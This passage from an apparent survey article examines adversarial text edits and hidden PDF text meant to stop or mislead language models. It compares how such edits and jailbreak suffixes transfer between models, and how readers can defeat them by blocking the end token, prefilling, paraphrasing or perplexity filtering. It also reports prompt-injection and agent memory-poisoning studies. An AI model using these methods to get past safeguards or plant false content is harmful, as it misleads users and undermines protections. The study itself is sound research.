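| TextFooler | similar embeddings | 2.72 | 2.47 | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | similar embeddings | 3.06 | 2.67 | 84.2% | 46.5% |
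| All nine methods | | 2.60 | 2.11 | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Unedited reviews | | 3.44 | | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Participants found CLARE's reviews clearer than TextFooler's and were less likely to suspect them, but CLARE preserved much less of the meaning. Participants recognised the sentiment of its reviews 55% of the time, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. This is the same trade-off as in Silent Guardian's BERT variant, measured with people. The comparison favours FGA because it changed at most 20% of the words, while most of the others could change up to 40%.

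When participants thought a review had been altered, they still missed about half of the replaced words. They picked out 45% of them, or 52% when they knew how many to look for.

In a study of edited reviews, readers found the text less clear, less faithful to the original and more suspicious when more words had been changed. Short texts protected by Silent Guardian probably have the same problem, because 15 replacements can affect more than a third of their tokens. Broken words like "revol" should also be easier to spot than the whole-word replacements in the study, while look-alike characters should be harder to spot.

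The study may overstate how much an ordinary reader would notice, because Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants that a program had altered some of the texts. The reviews were also at most 50 words long, and people may react differently to a few odd words in a long article.

Software is a poor substitute for such tests. A widely used grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the edited reviews, while participants said the edits had introduced errors in 40.6%. Participants were more likely to call a review computer-altered if they saw no grammar errors in it (73%) than if they saw some (45%). Their clarity ratings predicted suspicion much better. They suspected 87% of the reviews they rated least clear and 26% of those they rated clearest.

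Readers may not notice that a whole statement has been rewritten. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), researchers rewrote false accounts of events so that people or software would judge them true. 244 people, given a summary of each event, rated the altered accounts as realistic as the unaltered ones. But comparing an account with a summary could easily miss changed details, which would matter to an author.

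Two other studies are less informative. *Vision-fused Attack* (2024), which presents a method for misleading translation software, asked 105 people about 20 edited texts from six methods. Its method ranked first for preserving meaning, but participants compared a text with its original only if they had already said the edits didn't affect their understanding. *Adversarial Decoding* (2024) generates readable adversarial documents using an automatic readability score, which agreed well with the ratings of three student volunteers. A search for protective edits could perhaps use a similar score to reject unreadable candidates, but the score would not detect edits that change the meaning and still read fluently.

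Changing a page's appearance seems to bother readers much less than changing its words. *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (2026) tested visible watermarks designed to make models misread document pages. Fifteen volunteers gave 3,000 ratings of whether they could clearly read all the original text, numbers and symbols on a page. For one of the two adversarial watermarks, they said yes in 734 of 750 ratings (97.9%). The rates for both were within 0.8 percentage points of the rate for an ordinary watermark. The volunteers could zoom in and only had to say whether the text was legible, so the study didn't measure whether the marks slowed them down.

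No published study appears to have tested readers on a document edited to stop a model. A useful study would give people an edited article without telling them about the edits, ask questions about its content and compare their answers with those of people who read the original.

### Text hidden in PDF files

An author can avoid visible edits by hiding text in the file. *TrapDoc* (Jin, Sung and colleagues, 2025) does this with PDF files, mainly to catch students and peer reviewers who hand their work to a model. The hidden text misleads the model instead of stopping it, so its answer looks plausible but contains errors that a careful reader would notice.

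A PDF stores each page as a list of drawing instructions, some of which place pieces of text. TrapDoc splits these pieces into short segments and inserts other text between them at font size 0. Common viewers, including Adobe Reader and Chrome, don't display text of that size, so the page looks unchanged. A model gets the inserted text mixed with the original if it receives the stored text, but not if it receives only an image of the page.

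A language model writes the hidden text by copying the original's style and changing its facts. In one example, a conference with 500 participants becomes one with nearly 800. Jin and colleagues tested TrapDoc on two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. On 378 short programming tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 78.8% to 6.9%, and o4-mini's fell from 80.2% to 3.2%. TrapDoc didn't need the models' weights or a search that queried them repeatedly.

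One of the alternatives, a hidden statement that the visible paragraph was wrong, came closer to stopping a model. In 156 cases, o4-mini replied that it couldn't access the PDF, although it could read the file. GPT-4.1 still solved the tasks 66.9% of the time.

People who know the source can recognise the misleading answers. In a small blind test, evaluators checked model-written reviews of one research paper and consistently found the faults in those based on altered facts. One such review called the paper's translation system LuZhongYi instead of DuTongChuan. Someone who had not read the paper could easily believe the review. That person might be a student who is cheating, but could also be a reader who wanted a summary and now believes something false about the author's work, when an empty reply would have sent them back to the document.

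TrapDoc also shows that the edit ratio can be a poor measure of what people see. Its hidden text is usually about as long as the original, or longer, so the ratio is around 1 or more even though the page looks unchanged. *ExpShield* (2024), which adds text to a web page's source code to keep models from memorising the page, limits the same ratio and also requires the protected version to keep every token of the original. This requirement rules out replacements like "action comedy", which a limit on the ratio alone would allow.

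Hidden text can still affect people who copy or search a document. According to Jin and colleagues, dragging the cursor over the page or searching it doesn't reveal the hidden text. But extracted text can contain fragments of both versions, and they think the original is hard to reconstruct from it. Depending on the software, someone who copies a sentence to quote it could therefore paste a garbled one. A search for a visible word might also fail if hidden characters split that word in the file.

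Screen readers, which read documents aloud for blind people, might also read out both the false version and the true one, because they generally work from the stored text. Jin and colleagues did not test this. Silent Guardian's look-alike characters pose a similar but smaller risk. A screen reader might mispronounce a word that contains one, and a search for the normal spelling might not find the word.

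## Whether edits made for one model work on another

An author who edits a text to block language models usually doesn't know which model readers will use. One reader may paste the article into a commercial chatbot, while another may run a small open-weight model. Both may switch to a newer model after the text is published. If the edits don't work across models, the author has to guess which model to target, and a reader who gets an empty output can try a different one.

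### What models have in common

An edit made for one model may work on another if the two share weights, training data or a tokenizer. Developers often make a chat model by training an existing model further, which leaves much of the original intact, so an edit that exploits a quirk of the original may still work on the chat model. Models trained on similar text may also learn similar associations, even if they have no weights in common. Models with the same tokenizer receive the edited text as the same tokens.

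Models often have different end tokens. Zhao and colleagues point out that the end token is number 2 in LLaMA's vocabulary and number 100257 in GPT-4's. Different numbers don't by themselves stop an edit from working on another model, because the number never appears in the document and the edit only has to raise the probability of whichever token ends the output. But each model learns in training when to produce its end token, and may learn different cues. For example, the sounds that muted one Whisper model had no effect on others.

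A different chat template can also weaken the edits, even on a model with nearly the same weights.

### Silent Guardian on three related models

Zhao and colleagues tested each text they had optimised for LLaMA, Vicuna or Guanaco on the other two models. This is close to the easiest possible test of transfer, because all three models use the same tokenizer, and Vicuna and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA with further training.

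The table shows the stop probability for the novel passages. The figures in brackets are for passages optimised directly on the model being tested.

| Optimised on | Tested on | 40 tokens | 80 tokens | 120 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Vicuna | 0.10 (0.83) | 0.19 (0.81) | 0.41 (0.81) |
| Guanaco | Vicuna | 0.18 (0.83) | 0.22 (0.81) | 0.31 (0.81) |
| Vicuna | LLaMA | 0.13 (0.49) | 0.18 (0.56) | 0.16 (0.69) |
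| Guanaco | LLaMA | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.26 (0.56) | 0.28 (0.69) |
| Vicuna | Guanaco | 0.13 (0.57) | 0.25 (0.66) | 0.27 (0.67) |
| LLaMA | Guanaco | 0.23 (0.57) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.46 (0.67) |

*Silent Guardian* describes the bracketed figures as results on the model the edits were made for, but they match the results for the model being tested. In the first row, for instance, the bracketed 0.83 is Vicuna's own figure, while LLaMA's is 0.49.

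Zhao and colleagues conclude that edits to longer passages transfer better. The average over the six pairs rises from 0.17 at 40 tokens to 0.25 at 80 and 0.32 at 120. This is an increase from about a quarter of the direct result to a little under half. Only the edits made for Vicuna and tested on LLaMA do not follow this trend. Each figure is an average over ten passages, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single row.

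Even the best result, a stop probability of 0.46, offers little protection. A user who samples one reply is more likely to get an answer than an empty output, and three replies would all be empty only about 10% of the time. These figures are for the passage without an instruction. Adding an instruction roughly halved Vicuna's stop probability when the edits were made for Vicuna, and Zhao and colleagues did not test a new instruction and a new model together.

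The chatbot prompts transferred less well. The next table shows the stop probability averaged over the nine categories. The diagonal shows the results for edits tested on the model they were made for.

| Optimised on | Tested on Vicuna | Tested on LLaMA | Tested on Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| LLaMA | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Guanaco | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The 54 category averages behind the transfer figures range from 0.05 to 0.62, and 43 of them are below 0.3. The highest is for Fermi questions optimised on Guanaco and tested on Vicuna.

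Vicuna was by far the easiest model to stop with edits made for it, but those edits transferred worst to other models. Its end token already ranked near the top before any edit, so the search may have needed only small changes that were specific to Vicuna. On LLaMA, Vicuna's edits scored 0.07, not much better than the average of 0.03 for the PEZ baseline, which had access to LLaMA's weights.

Edits transferred best between LLaMA and Guanaco, relative to edits made for the tested model itself. LLaMA's edits were 48% as effective on Guanaco as Guanaco's own, and Guanaco's edits were 40% as effective on LLaMA as LLaMA's own. For the other pairs, the figure was between 17% and 36%. One possible reason is that Guanaco's developers used QLoRA, which leaves LLaMA's weights almost unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, while Vicuna's developers changed LLaMA's weights themselves.

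### Averaging the loss over two models

To improve transfer, Zhao and colleagues optimised the chatbot prompts on two models at once and tested them on the third. The search minimised

(*L*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>2</sub>) / 2,

where *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub> are the losses on the two models. An edit that helps on only one model does little for this average if it hurts on the other. The search therefore favours edits that exploit something the two have in common, which the third model may share.

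The table compares the results with those of the single-model searches, again averaged over the nine categories.

| Tested on | One model, average of the two | One model, better of the two | Two models together | Direct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Guanaco | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The average gain over the single-model searches is 0.11, which is a fair comparison for an author who can't tell in advance which of the two models would be better to use. Compared with the better of the two, the gain is only 0.04 to 0.12. The stop probability on the third model is still only about half of the direct result.

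The combined search did not always help. For Fermi questions, the stop probability fell from 0.35 to 0.30 on Guanaco and from 0.61 to 0.48 on Vicuna. The combined search also takes about twice as much compute, because it runs every trial text through both models.

Zhao and colleagues expect that adding more models to the search would improve transfer further. That seems plausible, but they had only three models, so a search on all three would have left none for testing transfer.

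### Different tokenizers

Silent Guardian's combined search works only if the models have the same vocabulary, because it adds the models' gradients, and each gradient has one entry per token. If entry 5,000 stands for "note" in one model and "ing" in another, the sum isn't a useful gradient for either token. Zhao and colleagues say that making edits work across tokenizers is challenging and leave it for future research.

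A second model's tokenizer may split the edited text differently from the tokenizer of the one model used in the search. A look-alike letter that is one token for LLaMA could be two or three for another model, and "grat attitude" could split in a different place. The second model would then receive a token sequence that was not tested during the search.

A search that doesn't use gradients can avoid the first of these problems. It can write each candidate as ordinary text, compute every model's loss using that model's own tokenizer and end token, and add up the losses. A gradient search could do something similar by taking its shortlists from one model and testing the candidates on all the models. Zhao and colleagues tried neither approach.

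Rejection-Oriented Perturbation Search (RPS) needs only token probabilities. Yan and colleagues have used it on models with different tokenizers, though to make them refuse rather than to make them produce the end token.

### Refusal suffixes on five Llama models

Yan and colleagues optimised suffixes jointly on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama 2 models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while Llama 3.1 has one of about 128,000. The search combined the log-probabilities of the refusal tokens across the three models. Yan and colleagues then tested the suffixes on two smaller models that were not used in the search. The table shows how often each model correctly guessed the author's attribute on the synthetic comments.

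| Model | Part of the joint search | No suffix | Suffix optimised on this model | Joint suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | yes | 53.71% | 1.71% | 4.95% |
| Llama-2-13B | yes | 56.19% | 4.38% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 57.14% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | no | 33.14% | not tested | 6.86% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no | 54.10% | not tested | 0% |

These results are much better than Silent Guardian's. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the suffix reduced correct guesses from 174 to 36 out of 525. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it worked every time. Searching for one suffix across three models also made it only slightly less effective on those models. Accuracy on Llama-2-7B was about three percentage points higher than with a suffix made for that model alone.

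But Meta made both new models by cutting down Llama-3.1-8B, which was in the search, and then training the smaller models partly on the outputs of larger Llama models. The test therefore shows transfer within a model family, and an author couldn't assume the same result for a model from another company.

Suffixes optimised on a single model also worked on others. Yan and colleagues report that suffixes made for Llama-2-7B notably reduced accuracy on Llama-2-13B, and that those made for the distilled DeepSeek model transferred similarly well. They conclude that RPS generalises across model sizes and architectures. Qwen2.5 is a likely exception, because they had to stop trying to induce refusals in it even when they optimised on it directly.

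RPS may transfer better than Silent Guardian for several reasons. Its suffix can contain any tokens, while Silent Guardian has to stay close to the original text. The printed suffix also includes a misspelt request to begin with an apology, which any model that follows instructions might obey. Llama models share much of their safety training, so a text that makes one refuse may well make another refuse.

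The tests also measured different things. With greedy decoding, a suffix succeeds if it makes the refusal tokens the most probable, even by a small margin. Silent Guardian reports probabilities, which would be well below 1 in such a case.

Aiming for a refusal does not guarantee transfer, though. The optimised blocker documents for retrieval systems also aimed for refusals, but they transferred poorly.

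### Jailbreak strings and the claim of universal transfer

Most of the evidence on how optimised strings transfer between models comes from jailbreaks. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco models and reported that these also worked on commercial models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Vicuna may have been an unusually good choice for the search, because its developers trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so it had learned to imitate some of the models that the suffixes were later tried on. The result nonetheless led many people to believe that such strings transfer to almost any model.

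Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim on 13 open-weight models. They optimised three 20-token strings for each of the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, then measured how much each string increased the share of harmful requests that a model answered. Strings made for Vicuna had some effect on Guanaco-7B, and strings from two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat. On average, the strings had no effect on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B or one of the Starling models.

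Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They treat both results with caution because OpenAI could have blocked such strings without announcing it.

Optimising strings on more resistant models did not help them transfer. Strings made for Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa, although the two models belong to the same family. This was partly because the strings were weak even on the models they were made for. Those optimised on Llama-2-13B increased its harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. The abstract of the later journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, is milder than the original title and describes the strings as "not consistently transferable".

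A jailbreak has to overcome a model's safety training, while a refusal suffix pushes the model in the same direction as that training. This might explain why refusal suffixes transferred from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B when jailbreaks did not. If so, the jailbreak studies underestimate how well refusal suffixes transfer. Those studies are less informative about edits that trigger the end token, because safety training mostly concerns what a model writes, not whether it writes anything.

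*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) reports another negative result, in a setting closer to an author's. It describes optimised strings that, when placed in a web page, make an AI agent respond as the attacker chose. The researchers tried some of these strings on Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B, but the strings did not work on either model. They suggest optimising on several models together, as Zou and colleagues did.

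### What predicts transfer

Since 2025, several groups have tried to explain why some strings transfer and others don't. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, optimised 10,000 jailbreak suffixes on each of four small open-weight models. They looked at the list of numbers that represents a prompt inside the model. The average of these lists for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones gives a "refusal direction", **v**. If **a** represents a request without the suffix and **a**′ represents it with the suffix, then

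push = **a** · **v** − **a**′ · **v**.

A suffix's push is the amount by which it lowers a request's score along the refusal direction, so a suffix that lowers the score from 8 to 3 has a push of 5. In all four models, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on requests they had not been optimised for. Whether two requests had similar meanings mattered much less.

Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between two of the models. Suffixes made for Llama-3.2-1B, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen2.5-3B than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. The Qwen suffixes succeeded so rarely on Llama that the analysis found no significant predictors.

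Silent Guardian's results on the chatbot prompts follow a similar pattern. LLaMA was the hardest of the three models to stop and Vicuna the easiest. In each of the three pairs, edits made for the harder model kept a larger share of the direct result when used on the other model. The shortest novel passages are an exception, since edits made for LLaMA did slightly worse on Vicuna than edits made for Vicuna did on LLaMA. An author who can search on only one model might still do better to choose one that is hard to stop, provided the search succeeds on that model.

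Transfer also seems to depend on how similarly two models represent text internally. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly, and they measured the similarity of two models by how much these sets overlapped. They also gave every model 10,329 jailbreak prompts. Prompts that worked well on one model tended to work on similar models, and no pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer.

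These were ready-made jailbreaks from a fixed collection, many of which rely on tactics such as role-play. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) used strings optimised with GCG, which are closer to the edits an author would make. Within a model family, similarity and transfer were strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.91). Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar models had slightly less transfer. Similarity therefore seems useful for predicting transfer only between models in the same family.

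It is also uncertain whether jailbreaks transfer because models represent prompts similarly. Wertheizer and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to represent harmful prompts differently from another model, and the success rate of transferred jailbreaks fell from 36% to about 1%. But the rate fell to 0% when they left out this step and kept the rest of the training, which included training towards refusal. The resulting model also refused many more harmless requests.

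Angell and colleagues made one model more similar to another. In one case, they trained Qwen2.5-14B on Gemma-2-27B's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with some of Qwen's own refusals. This raised the two models' similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreak suffixes optimised on the trained Qwen then worked better on Gemma than those optimised on the original Qwen.

An author could try this with a commercial model by collecting its ordinary answers, training an open-weight model to imitate them and running the search on the imitation. Researchers used this method to find the phrase that cut Bing's translations short. The end token adds a difficulty, because the ordinary answers include examples of the commercial model ending a complete answer but none of it stopping before the first word.

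*Jumping the Line* (Dai, Shahout and Sharif, 2026) covers servers that answer short requests first, using a small predictor to estimate the length of each answer from the model's internal numbers. Dai and colleagues used GCG to optimise 20-token suffixes that lower this estimate. They tested transfer in both directions between Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies and have different tokenizers, and report that the suffixes can transfer.

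An optimised suffix can have a similar effect inside two unrelated models. But the suffixes mainly lowered the predictor's estimate of how long the model's answer would be, and the actual length changed much less. Lowering that estimate is much easier than making the model stop.

### Current frontier models

No one appears to have published a test of Silent Guardian's edits, universal end-token strings or RPS suffixes on a current frontier model. All the positive transfer results for these edits come from small open-weight models, mostly from the LLaMA and Llama families. Zhao and colleagues left out the GPT models, partly because they expected transfer to require a similar architecture. Yan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only with their rewriting method.

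The texts that have stopped newer commercial models work differently. Claude's test refusal string relied on a rule in Anthropic's service, and TabooRAG's documents stopped GPT-5.2 with ordinary prose. A claim that a court has restricted some information means much the same to any capable model, while the effect of a broken word or a strange suffix depends much more on how a particular model processes it.

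An author can check whether an edit transfers without having a model's weights. They can paste the protected text into the main commercial chatbots several times, with the requests that readers are likely to make, and count the empty outputs and refusals. The results hold only for the versions tested, so the author has to repeat the check whenever a company changes its model.

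## How the protection can be removed or bypassed

A reader can counter an edit that works on their model by changing the software's settings or the text itself. Zhao and colleagues discuss three countermeasures: adding text around the document, making small changes to its words, and splitting it into different tokens. They don't discuss the easiest one, which is to prevent the model from generating the end token.

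### Forbidding the end token

Common software for running open-weight models lets the user set a minimum output length. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the min_new_tokens setting gives the end token a score of minus infinity until the output has the required number of tokens, according to the documentation page *Utilities for Generation*. In the page's example, a small model continues "A number:" with "one" and stops. With a minimum of two new tokens, it writes "one thousand". vLLM, a program for serving models, has a similar setting called min_tokens.

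The softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a probability of 0. If the end token had probability *q*, forbidding it multiplies the probability of every other token by 1/(1 − *q*). In the toy vocabulary from the earlier softmax example, the end token had a probability of 0.88 and the word "all" had only 0.05. Forbidding the end token returns "all" to 0.44.

Setting the stop token's score to minus infinity defeats both Silent Guardian's edits and universal shutdown strings, because nothing in the document can raise that score. This requires no knowledge of the edits and adds almost no computation.

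A minimum of one token may be too low, since the model could write a line break and then stop. A minimum of 50 would prevent that but add some padding when the right answer is short. The quality of the answers is also uncertain, because the edits may have changed the relative probabilities of the other tokens, and Zhao and colleagues didn't examine what the models would write if they couldn't stop.

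A minimum length doesn't prevent a refusal, because a refusal consists of ordinary words. At most, it makes the refusal longer. vLLM also accepts a list of forbidden words, which could block "cannot" after "I", but the model could still write "Sorry, I can't".

### Starting the answer or changing the model

A better way around a refusal is to write the first few words of the answer, such as "The author probably lives in", and let the model continue. This skips the first two tokens of the reply, which are the only ones that Rejection-Oriented Perturbation Search (RPS) optimises, though the model might still refuse later in the sentence. The same method should weaken edits that target the end token, because the search raised that token's probability only at the start of the output. Starting DeepSeek-R1's output with a single space got around the fault that left its answers empty.

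People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't write the start of the model's answer themselves. They can still ask again, since replies are normally sampled and can differ each time, or paste the text into another chatbot. Switching models is effective because edits made for one model often fail on another, even when the two are as closely related as Vicuna and LLaMA.

A more laborious option is searching for extra text that lowers the stop probability again. Zhao and colleagues argue that the search is slow and could lead the model away from the user's question. Both objections seem reasonable, but someone who can compute gradients for this search has the model's weights and can simply block the end token.

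### Random changes to the words

Zhao and colleagues tested random changes to the protected text. In the 120-token novel passages optimised on Vicuna, they inserted words, deleted words or replaced them with synonyms. The table shows the average stop probability after these edits.

| Share of words changed | Inserted | Deleted | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
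| 10% | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 15% | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

A passage of this length has about 90 words, so 5% is four or five words. The search makes at most 15 replacements per passage, so a random 5% of the words would include fewer than one of them on average. Yet the stop probability fell by about two-fifths. The protection must therefore depend on the exact wording of much of the passage, including words the search did not change.

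In reply, Zhao and colleagues point out that heavy changes also destroy information in the text. This objection is fair when 20% of the words are deleted, but much weaker at 5%. Silent Guardian's edits changed about 6% of the characters in passages of this length, so deleting 5% of the words does roughly as much damage as the protection did. Someone could also make several copies with different words missing and compare the model's answers, since a word missing from one copy would almost always be present in the others.

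### Correcting characters and spelling

Correcting the text adds information because it brings the text closer to what the author wrote. The objection about lost information depends on the changes being random.

Look-alike characters are the easiest to correct. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", but a short program can replace it in any otherwise Latin word. The program can also convert stray mid-sentence capitals to lowercase. These two kinds of edit made up a significant portion of Silent Guardian's replacements, and undoing them restores the original letters exactly.

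Broken words are harder to correct. A simple spelling checker might flag "grat" in "grat attitude" without finding the right correction, while a language model would probably restore "gratitude". Neither would detect that "but" has replaced "and", because both words are correct English. But the cleaned text doesn't have to match the original everywhere to weaken the protection. If four or five random changes remove two-fifths of the stop probability, correcting the replacements the search made should remove more. Silent Guardian's tests don't include correction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

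The closest measurements come from text classifiers. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), Gupta, Blum and colleagues trained a language model called ATINTER to undo adversarial edits. They edited each training text with TextFooler, a word-replacement method, and trained ATINTER to recover the original from every intermediate version and to leave unedited texts unchanged.

They then measured how often a classifier of film reviews still gave the right answer when an attacker tried to fool it.

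| Attack | What it changes | Without ATINTER | With ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | words | 4.8% | 24.0% |
| PWWS | words | 13.4% | 22.9% |
| TextBugger | words and characters | 31.3% | 40.5% |
| DeepWordBug | characters | 18.6% | 25.3% |
| BAE | words, using BERT | 33.9% | 34.2% |

Accuracy on unedited reviews fell only from 92.4% to 92.0%. ATINTER also helped against attacks that alter characters within words, although it was trained only on word replacements. It barely helped against BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT, as one variant of Silent Guardian does. Fluent replacements may be harder to undo, but they are also the most likely to change the meaning.

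The gains on film reviews look modest partly because the attacker could keep querying the classifier with ATINTER in place and adapt to it, which an author who has already published a text can't do. On news items, ATINTER raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.2% to 73.0%. Larger rewriters also worked better. Average accuracy across the five attacks on film reviews was 20.4% with no rewriter, 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter and 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Current language models are far larger, but Gupta and colleagues tested only classification, where a rewriter can succeed without recovering every detail.

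### Splitting the text differently and paraphrasing it

Retokenization keeps every character of the text but splits it into different tokens. For example, the software could pass "studying" to the model as "study" and "ing". Models can usually still read the text because they have seen many misspelt and broken words in training, but the token sequence is no longer the one that the search optimised. Zhao and colleagues accept that this would weaken their edits but say that it also makes the model perform worse.

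In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) measured both effects on jailbreak suffixes found with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). In one test, they made the tokenizer, which builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, skip 40% of the merges at random. In another, they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt first. The table shows how often the models answered harmful requests.

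| | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 5% | 31% |
| With suffix | 79% | 96% |
| With suffix, different tokens | 52% | 52% |
| With suffix, paraphrased | 5% | 33% |

Retokenization removed some of the suffix's effect, and paraphrasing removed nearly all of it. When paraphrasing, GPT-3.5 usually left the suffix out. Retokenization didn't help on a third model, Falcon-7B, but that model already answered 78% of the harmful requests without a suffix.

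Retokenization also lowered Vicuna's win rate from 54% to 48% and Guanaco's from 53% to 49% on a standard test that compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with reference answers. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 10%, partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes answered the instruction instead of rewording it. A user who would otherwise get an empty output would probably accept either loss.

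Paraphrasing works only if the edits don't stop the paraphrasing model from reading the text, a limitation that matters more for protected documents than for jailbreaks. Anyone who has a model that can read the text could use it for the whole task, so paraphrasing is mainly useful when the final step needs a particular model. It also loses the author's exact wording, which doesn't matter for a summary but defeats the purpose if someone wants to imitate the author's style.

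An author could try to make the edits survive a paraphrase. Jain and colleagues found a prompt that made Llama-2-7B-chat return all ten tokens of a chosen adversarial string when the model was told to paraphrase the prompt. But they had the model's weights, and an author rarely knows which model a reader will use.

### Finding and cutting off an added string

A reader who spots a shutdown string or an RPS suffix can delete it. Software can find such strings by looking for text with high perplexity.

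In a long document, the software has to check short stretches separately. Suppose an article of 1,980 tokens has a perplexity of 16 and the author adds 20 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000. Because perplexity averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, the whole document's perplexity rises only to about 17. A ten-token window within the added text would still have a perplexity of 10,000.

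Jain and colleagues tested a filter that measures perplexity in windows of ten tokens. It caught every GCG suffix they tried on five models, but it also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions. When they changed GCG's search to favor low-perplexity suffixes too, only about 20% got past the filter at the strongest setting at which the attack still had any effect.

The filter is meant to reject suspicious prompts. If a service rejected a protected document, the document's author would get the result they wanted, so detecting the string helps the reader only if the software then removes it and tries again.

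Silent Guardian's scattered edits are harder to remove this way, because each stretch of text mixes the author's words with altered ones. One approach is to test each word by deleting it, and leave it out if the remaining text becomes easier to predict. *LinkPrompt* (2024), which introduced more natural-looking trigger phrases for classifiers, tested a filter of this kind. The filter greatly lowered accuracy on both tasks tested, and some of the weaker triggers worked better after filtering. This supports the objection about lost information, at least for crude deletion.

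Fluent text is even harder to detect. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack that plants false entries in the stored memory of AI agents. A strict perplexity limit blocked some older attacks but was less effective against these more natural entries, unless it was tightened until the agent became noticeably less useful. Fluent edits could also make a document's protection harder to detect, but those made so far have changed what the text says.

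### Reading the page as an image

A reader can also take a screenshot and extract the text with optical character recognition (OCR). Zhao and colleagues say that their edits are less vulnerable to OCR than protections based on unusual character codes. This is plausible for words like "revol", which look just as wrong in a screenshot. But OCR identifies letters by their shape, so it would usually turn a Cyrillic "а" in an English word back into a Latin one. It would also leave out hidden text such as TrapDoc's.

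Some models accept images directly and convert them into lists of numbers without first turning them into text tokens, so they never receive the token sequence that the search optimised. Silent Guardian's edits would probably have little effect on these models, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

### A published text is fixed

Many countermeasures don't exist yet when the author publishes. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for protective edits to images.

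*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examined Fawkes and LowKey, two tools people use to alter their photos before posting them online. A face recognition model trained on the altered photos should fail to recognise the same person in unaltered ones. But the user alters each photo only once, while the company that collects it can choose its model years later. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and no longer worked against a recognition model published in March 2021, whose developers hadn't set out to defeat it.

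A company that doesn't want to wait can run the public tool on its own photos and train a model on the pairs of altered and unaltered versions. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this, and their model resisted both tools. They conclude that there can't be an arms race, because an improved tool protects only new photos, and the company can keep using the old ones. They also warn that such tools may lead people to post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

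Tools that protect artists' styles have also been bypassed. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which alter artworks so that an image generator trained on them can't copy the style. The most effective countermeasure was to add random noise to each image and then enlarge it with a standard program. People compared pictures from a generator trained on the cleaned images with pictures from one trained on unprotected art. For each tool, the median across ten artists showed people preferring the first kind more than 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference.

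The developers of Glaze responded with version 2.1, which resists these specific methods. Hönig and colleagues point out that the update doesn't help with art already online, and that old copies remain in archives even if the artist uploads a new version. *GLEAN* (2024) then reported promising results from a remover trained on images protected by version 2.1.

Later removal tools were trained on the output of protection tools. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a removal tool called LightShed, which estimates the changes in a protected image and subtracts them. Such training may be unnecessary, because *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general image-editing models can outperform tools built to remove protection.

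The comparison with text is imperfect because these image tools interfere with training, while a protected document is meant to stop a model that is already trained. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that attacks on trained models usually favour the attacker, who can study the model first and then adapt. But that advantage goes to whoever acts last, which here is the reader, who chooses the model, settings and cleaning tool after the author has published.

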